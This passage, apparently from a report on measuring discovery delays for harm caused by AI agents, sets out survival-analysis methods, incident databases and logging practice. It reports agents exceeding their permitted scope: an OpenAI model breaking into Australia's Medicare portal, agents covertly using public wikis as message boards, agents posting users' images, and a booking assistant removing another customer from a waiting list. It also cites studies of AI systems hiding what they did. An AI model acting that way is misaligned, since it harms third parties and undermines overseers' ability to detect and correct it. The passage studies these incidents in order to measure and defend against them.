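Code can be corrected without anyone discovering harm, and vice versa. A programmer may correct an error before it affects any user, which a study of harm would treat as a competing event. Or a company may discover that an agent's code has overcharged customers, refund them and switch the feature off without editing the faulty line. The line then counts as surviving in the data, even though the company has discovered the harm.

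When a fault is both discovered and fixed, the two dates can differ. If customers report a fault on 5 May and a programmer fixes it on 20 June, a code-survival study records the June date, so a team that postpones repairs would look slow to discover harm.

Commit labels can also be misleading. Rahman and colleagues describe a commit whose title begins "fix: update PHP SDK code style". It was the first change to 128 of Devin's lines, and it only restyled them to pass the project's automatic checks. The keyword rules classified it as corrective because of the word "fix", while two of the three language models classified it as an improvement to existing code. In the earlier study, a keyword rule that looked for "auth", as in authentication, matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. This inflated the share of preventive changes, a category that includes security work,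 to 29.7 per cent for agents' code, against 18.8 per cent for human code.

Some early fixes may be part of the original job. When Devin changed its own code, it typically did so within three days of the merge. In a sample of 20 of these changes, 14 continued the work of the original pull request or did the next in a series of similar tasks. Copilot typically changed its own code about six weeks after the merge, and 14 of 20 such changes were later maintenance. A short time to the first fix could therefore mean that an agent works in stages and that its code caused no harm.

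The rate of fixes also depends on how hard people look for faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4 per cent of lines are faulty in both agents' code and human code. Programmers distrust agents' code and check it more often, so within six months they find and fix 60 per cent of its faulty lines, but only 40 per cent of the faulty human lines. Corrective changes then affect 2.4 per cent of agents' lines and 1.6 per cent of human lines. This ratio of 1.5 is about the same as in Xia and Miller's study, even though both kinds of code are equally faulty. After six months, more faulty lines would also remain in the human code (2.4 per cent, compared with 1.6).

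Agents made close to half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines in Xia and Miller's data. If asking an agent for a fix takes little effort, projects that use agents may correct small faults that other projects would tolerate. That would raise the corrective rate without an increase in harm.

Rahman and colleagues describe a study with a stricter outcome, in which Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for a later pull request that edited the same file within 30 days and then verified that it was a fix. The odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high after an agent's pull request as after a human one. Verification removes mislabelled commits, but the outcome is still a repair, which may come before any harm or long after the harm is discovered. To study harm with these data, researchers would have to link each fix to a bug report or complaint and record when someone first recognised the damage.

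### Studies that count an agent's steps

Other studies measure time in steps within a task. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim one point and end the run, or wait. An agent that waited through all 20 steps received two points. The researchers ran this test 84,540 times with eight language models, varying the character the agent was told to play and whether it could see other agents' choices.

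The event was the first claim, and runs without one were censored at step 20. No other ending could prevent a claim, so there were no competing events. Every run had the same limit, so the Kaplan–Meier method had no missing data to correct for, but it still showed when the claims happened.

Agents claimed the point in 14,025 runs, or 16.6 per cent of the total, although Bogdanov and colleagues give the overall rate as 17.6 per cent. In about 6 per cent of runs, agents claimed it at the start. These made up more than a third of all claims, and the rest were spread over the remaining steps. Letting agents see one another's choices had almost no effect on how often they claimed.

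To compare conditions, the researchers used a hazard model for separate steps:

log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = αₜ + βx

Here h(t) is the probability that an agent claims at step t if it has not done so before, αₜ lets this probability differ from step to step, and x describes the condition, such as the agent's assigned character. The data contain one row for each step an agent reached. A run that ended with a claim at the fifth step contributes five rows, and only the last has a claim. An analyst could use the same layout for the clerk's monthly checks described earlier, with one row per action per check.

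Bouke's model of agents that exceed their permitted scope adds competing events to this kind of analysis. At each attempt, an agent may complete the task as authorised, stop safely (for example by reporting that the task is impossible), produce an effect outside its scope, or carry on. Any of the first three ends the run. If the system blocks an out-of-scope attempt, the run continues. A run that reaches its limit on attempts before any of those three happens is right-censored.

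With constant hazards, the probability of an out-of-scope effect within a given number of attempts follows the same formula as the cumulative incidence of discovery, with attempts in place of months. Bouke uses this formula to show why a rate measured at one attempt limit can mislead. Suppose a run can end only in completion or an out-of-scope effect, and the two are equally likely at each attempt. Given unlimited attempts, half of all runs would end with an out-of-scope effect. With a limit of 10 attempts, the share is 9.1 per cent if each ending has a 1 per cent chance per attempt, and 44.6 per cent if each has a 10 per cent chance.

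The hazard of an out-of-scope effect is also a product of two probabilities:

Hazard of an out-of-scope effect = chance that the agent attempts one × chance that the attempt succeeds

A hazard of 2 per cent could come from an agent that makes such an attempt 10 per cent of the time in a system that blocks 80 per cent of attempts, or from one that does so 2.5 per cent of the time in a system that blocks 20 per cent. An evaluator can tell these cases apart only by also recording the blocked attempts. Bouke cautions that this does not fully separate the agent from its surroundings, because what an agent attempts depends partly on what the system offers and which earlier attempts it blocked.

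Bouke then checked 102 safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026 for the information the model needs. Of these, 87 recorded an out-of-scope effect or a violation of the task's specification. Only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, and 20 did both. In 79 evaluations, running out of attempts counted as failure, along with other unsuccessful endings. None of the 102 reported everything needed to estimate the whole model.

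Merging these endings can hide an increase in the most important one. On each attempt in the invented example below, an agent has a 10 per cent chance of completing the task, a 3 per cent chance of stopping safely and a 2 per cent chance of producing an out-of-scope effect.

| Limit on attempts | Completed | Stopped safely | Out-of-scope effect | Ran out of attempts | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
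| 5 | 37.1% | 11.1% | 7.4% | 44.4% | 62.9% |
| 10 | 53.5% | 16.1% | 10.7% | 19.7% | 46.5% |
| 20 | 64.1% | 19.2% | 12.8% | 3.9% | 35.9% |

If an evaluation reported only the last column, the agent would appear to become more reliable as the limit rises, even though out-of-scope effects become more common. The column also combines safe stops with the outcome the evaluation is meant to detect, although a safe stop may be the best available response to an impossible task.

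The figures for 20 attempts assume that the hazards stay the same when the limit changes. Bouke points out that this may not hold if the agent knows its limit, because it may behave differently when few attempts remain. In that case, results from a limit of 10 attempts would still be valid for that limit, but they couldn't be used to predict results for a limit of 20.

All these studies stop measuring time when the agent acts, before the time to discovery begins. In the earlier example of the deleted bank details, a step-based study might record that the agent deleted them on its seventh attempt, but not the 37 days that passed before a clerk discovered the harm. An ordinary evaluation could not measure that delay either, because the test environment records the agent's action immediately, so nobody has to discover it.

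## What can incident records and deployment logs show?

Public incident records can show how long some harms took to become public. They seldom include when someone first recognised the harm, and they cannot show how often agents cause harm. A company could learn both from a log of everything its agents do, if the log also records when and why people stopped checking each action.

### Delays in public databases

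*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three public databases: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Merging duplicates left 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026. The records gave a start date for the harm in 4,276 of these, fewer than half. Where both dates were available, the date under which a database listed the incident came a median of 117 days after the harm began, and the middle half of the gaps ran from 5 to 485 days.

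This gap differs from the discovery delay, because people may recognise a harm on the day it happens but see it enter a database only after a newspaper covers it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a mean reporting delay of 170 days for 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles, although people usually notice a car crash at once. For incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), the median delay after 2021 was one day. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a few very late reports can raise a mean far above the median. Editors can also take days, weeks or months to add entries, according to *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026).

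The way databases date their entries can make the gap between the start of a harm and its listing too short or too long. The AI Incident Database lists the Medicare break-in under 18 June 2026, the day it happened, so the gap is zero even though OpenAI took 54 days to discover the break-in. Allmendinger and colleagues stopped collecting from that database on 1 September, so their figures don't include this case. Rounding can make the gap too long. When the researchers knew only the month or year in which a harm began, they used the first day of that period. A harm that began in November 2024 but was recorded only as "2024" would be dated 1 January. If a database listed it that December, the gap would be 11 months instead of one.

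Agents account for only a small part of these data. Allmendinger and colleagues do not count them separately, but 43 per cent of the incidents involve malicious use of AI, such as deepfake scams, and 13 per cent are failures of AI systems, a category that includes Tesla crashes. Some agent incidents fall under other headings. For example, in a case from April 2026 that the researchers classify as a security vulnerability, hackers persuaded Meta's support assistant to give them access to other people's Instagram accounts. The median of 117 days is therefore weak evidence of how long harm from agents takes to become public, and even weaker evidence of how long it takes anyone to discover it.

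### The dates in the Medicare case

The public record of the Medicare break-in is unusual because it includes the date of discovery as well as the dates of notification and disclosure. All dates in the table are in eastern Australian time.

| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| The model breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team is documenting the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
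| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| The prime minister announces the breach | 24 September | 97 |

The first three dates come from documents described by Information Age, which put the email at 2.42 am and indicate that nobody saw it until 11 September. The last comes from SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). That article was published early on 24 September in Australia, when it was still 23 September in New York, where the prime minister was speaking.

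Other accounts imply 84 days to the email and 98 to the announcement. Bouke, for example, dates the break-in to 18 June and the disclosure to 24 September. The extra day appears because the first is the local date in America and the second is the local date in Australia. A one-day error hardly matters here, but it would matter for harms that people usually discover within hours.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI discovered the break-in while reviewing earlier runs, so the 54-day delay depends heavily on when that review happened. If the model had broken in two months earlier, on 18 April, and the same review had found it on 11 August, the delay would have been 115 days, although the intrusion would have been no harder to notice.

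The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained mainly about the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery of the breach and its email. "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all," he said, according to Cyprus Mail. He said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before the discovery, but not the delay in notification.

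### How often discovery dates are missing

Besides the 102 evaluations described in the previous section, Bouke examined 22 publicly documented incidents in which an agent acted, or tried to act, outside its permitted scope. Twelve happened in evaluations, six in internal tests, and three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services. Only one, a database deletion in July 2025 that matches the Replit case, happened in deployment.

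Bouke's table has columns for the month of each event and the month of its disclosure, but none for discovery. Bouke notes that detection dates are missing for most incidents that occurred in evaluations. The table gives both the event and disclosure months for 19 of the 22 incidents, and the gap between them ranges from zero to 11 months, with a median of three.

Some of these gaps depend on which event is counted as the start. The table dates the Hugging Face case to May 2026, apparently because OpenAI's report describes an early warning on 8 May, but the attack took place in July. Disclosure also came in July, so the gap is two months if measured from May and less than one month if measured from the attack.

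Disclosure can also come long after discovery. The table lists a case in which agents used a public wiki as a message board in May, which was disclosed in September. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed such an incident, on a German wiki, only after Reuters had written about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. Discovery therefore took less than the four months in the table, but we can't tell how much less.

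Outsiders discover some of the activity. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that researchers had found close to 30 edits by agents on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. The agents had made the edits between May and July, leaving links to help each other with tasks. An edit from the start of May went undiscovered for at most 131 days, and one from the end of July for at most 40, since the teacher or OpenAI may have noticed them earlier.

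The same article describes evidence in a log outside OpenAI. Vanderbilt University's public statistics page showed that agents had requested a single news page tens of thousands of times. Those requests left the agents' database queries, and one user's access key, in a record that anyone could read. A developer who searches only its own logs can miss such evidence.

None of the dated incidents in Bouke's table happened after July 2026. Bouke's search ended on 26 September, and if disclosure typically takes about three months, most incidents from August and September would not yet have been public. The lack of later incidents in the table doesn't show that agents behaved better in August.

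### Correcting for slow discoveries

Right truncation makes people seem to discover harm faster than they do, but an analyst can correct part of this error if the list of harms includes the date each one began.

In an invented example, 100 harms begin in each of three months. People find 50 of each month's harms in the same month, 25 the next month and 25 the month after. A researcher closes the database at the end of the third month.

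| Month the harm began | Found in the same month | Found one month later | Found two months later | In the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | Not yet | 75 |
| 3 | 50 | Not yet | Not yet | 50 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 25 | 225 |

People found 150 of the 225 harms in the database (67 per cent) in the month the harm began, although the true share is 50 per cent. The average delay appears to be 0.44 months, but it is actually 0.75.

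The error arises because a harm from the third month could enter the database only if someone found it immediately. To correct it, the analyst works from the longest delay to the shortest, using at each step only the months early enough for a delay of that length to appear.

Only harms from the first month could have a recorded delay of two months. People found 75 of those 100 within one month, so the first factor is 0.75. Only harms from the first two months could have a recorded delay of one month. People found 150 of those within one month, including 100 in the month they occurred, so the second factor is 100/150. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.5, the correct 50 per cent.

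The general formula is

F̂(d) / F̂(D) = ∏ (1 − rⱼ / mⱼ), taken over all delays j longer than d, up to D

Here F̂(d) is the estimated share of harms found within a delay of d, and D is the longest delay the database could contain. Among harms that began early enough for a delay of j months to appear in the database, rⱼ were found after exactly j months and mⱼ after j months or less. This is a Kaplan–Meier calculation run backwards in time.

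The researcher can also estimate how many discoveries are still to come. The 50 harms from the third month should be half of those that people will find within two months, which implies a total of 100. The 75 from the second month should be three quarters, which also implies 100. The corrected total for all three months is therefore 300 instead of 225. Abraham and colleagues use a correction of this kind, called *nowcasting*, before they look for trends in AI incidents.

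The left side of the formula is a ratio because the database contains no information about F(D), the share of all harms that people find within the longest observable delay. The estimate of 50 per cent applies only to harms found within two months. Suppose another 100 harms begin each month and people find each one six months later. The database would contain the same 225 cases and the estimate would still be 50 per cent, but the true share found in the first month would be 25 per cent. The estimate would also be the same if people never found those extra harms. Widely used agents are recent, so nobody has been able to observe delays of many years.

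The method also assumes that people find harms equally fast in every month. If better monitoring let people find 80 of the third month's 100 harms immediately, the estimated share would stay at 50 per cent because the formula does not use that month. The correction would then turn 80 discoveries into an estimate of 160 harms, and better monitoring would look like an increase in harm. A company-wide review could cause a similar error by bringing forward the discovery of many recent harms at once.

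Even when the assumption holds, the estimate can be imprecise. The factor for the longest delay depends only on the oldest harms, which are often few, and an error in it affects the estimates for all shorter delays.

### Why the Agent Incident Registry gives no failure rate

The Agent Incident Registry is larger than Bouke's collection and covers only agent-related events. Kumar and colleagues gathered 602 candidate reports from sources such as incident databases, security advisories, news reports and court records. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. The agent itself took the action in 380 of them.

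Of the 380 registry records in which an agent acted, 124 involved harm to a real person or organisation. We cannot calculate the rate of harm per action from these records, because companies do not publish how many actions their agents execute.

Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records, or 38 per cent, but this share depends mostly on how the events became public, so dividing by the number of records does not solve the problem.

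| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack observed in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If researchers published another 487 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall to 19 per cent without any change in how agents behave. Individual publishers also affect the results. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted as an agent, 24 per cent involved real harm, but the share rose to 31 per cent when Kumar and colleagues removed the records from one security research website.

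The same problem can make comparisons between agents misleading. Within those 336 records, real harm occurred in 54 per cent of cases involving fully autonomous systems and 8 per cent of those involving assistants, which have the least autonomy. But 76 of the 83 records on assistants were vulnerability reports or research demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues gave each level of autonomy in the full registry the same mix of sources, the share of cases with real harm was between 34 and 45 per cent at every level. They caution that some of the groups used in this adjustment contain only one or two records.

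A record can also represent events of very different sizes. The registry counts a malware campaign with many victims as one incident, the same as the deletion of one company's database. Kumar and colleagues could not analyse whether damage was reversible because the registry has too little information about it, so an analyst could not use the registry to separate complete rollbacks from partial ones. A Kaplan–Meier curve also needs actions that people followed for a time without finding harm, and the registry contains none.

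California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days and the distance driven each year, which provides a denominator for collision rates. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than 4 such incidents in a month, whereas the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12), and allowing for late reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20.

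The mileage data also changed the apparent trend. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was roughly constant, but the number per million autonomous miles seemed to fall, although the decline was not statistically significant. The closest equivalent of mileage for agents would be the number of executed actions, preferably by type, because an agent that mostly reads files has fewer chances to do damage than one that sends payments.

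Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to avoid some of the delay and selection in news-based databases by searching for transcripts posted on X. Among more than 183,000 transcripts, they identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system showed signs of pursuing goals its users did not want, or of hiding what it was doing. The person who posts a transcript has usually noticed the problem, so any harm it describes was usually discovered no later than the date of the post. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing such behaviour rose 1.7-fold, which makes it less likely that growing public interest explains the whole increase. But people may have been using agents much more by March, so the comparison does not show that each action had become riskier.

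### What a deployer's log needs

A company that deploys agents can count the actions missing from public records. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) advises organisations to log what agents do and the results, and to be able to review those actions and reverse them where necessary. Bouke recommends that incident reports give the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure. To estimate the time to discovery, a company also needs to record how long it checked each action for harm, including the actions that turned out to be harmless.

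The invented log below has one row for each executed action. The company normally checks for harm for 90 days.

| Action | Executed (UTC) | Last date of checks | Ending and reason | Discovery interval | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted supplier A's bank details | 3 March, 14:05 | 1 June | Discovery after a failed payment | 9 April | 17 |
| Deleted supplier B's bank details | 3 March, 14:06 | 1 June | Discovery, recorded at an audit | 31 March to 30 April | 17 |
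| Deleted supplier C's bank details | 3 March, 14:07 | 1 June | Checks ended with no harm found | | 17 |
| Overwrote delivery addresses | 4 March, 09:30 | 2 June | Complete rollback on 4 March, during a routine restore | | |
| Changed a billing setting | 5 March, 11:00 | 20 March | Checks ended because the customer closed the account | | |

The execution time includes a time zone, which avoids the one-day ambiguity in the Medicare case. Each action's entry would also include the agent's version and the safeguards in place, so that the analyst could compare them.

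The last date of checks is the last day on which someone able to record harm was still looking for it. Without this date, an analyst cannot distinguish an action that caused no harm for 90 days from one that nobody examined after the first week. If engineers roll back an action, the log should keep the date on which checks would have ended without the rollback, so that an analyst fitting a Fine–Gray model does not have to estimate how long the action could have been followed.

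A later review of old actions adds a new period of checks. If the company re-examines all its March actions in September, it should record the review for every action staff examined, not only those where they found harm.

Records need to include the reason observation ended as well as the type of ending, because the reason helps the analyst judge whether the censoring was independent. For example, a rollback during a routine restore is weaker evidence about whether the change was harmful than a rollback prompted by suspicion. Similarly, "customer left after a billing complaint" and "customer went out of business" can both end the checks on the same day, but the first is more likely to be related to harm from the agent's action.

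The discovery interval runs from the earliest to the latest date on which someone could first have recognised the harm. It is a single date for supplier A but a range for supplier B, because staff remembered only that they noticed the problem between two monthly audits. Recording both limits lets the analyst use Turnbull's method. Notification and public disclosure belong in separate fields.

The three deletions all followed one faulty instruction, so they share an incident number, which the analyst can use to cluster the standard errors. Supplier C's entry has the same number even though nobody found harm.

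The company also needs to connect each action with everyone it may have affected. Bouke's table includes a July 2026 case in which several agents posted users' images to public hosting sites. A developer that finds such images can warn their owners only if its records link each image to an account. If a company found 500 images and could link only 350 to accounts, it would know when it discovered each image, but it could not ask the owners of the other 150 whether anyone had since misused their pictures. If most of those 150 came from deleted accounts, the company's figures for later misuse would mainly describe the customers who stayed.

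Logs that link actions only to the account that used the agent may not be enough to trace a harm to the agent. In August, ASD (2026) described an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The user got what they had asked for, so the person most likely to complain was the removed customer, who had never used the assistant. Staff could trace that complaint to the agent only if the log also identified the waiting-list entry that the agent had removed.
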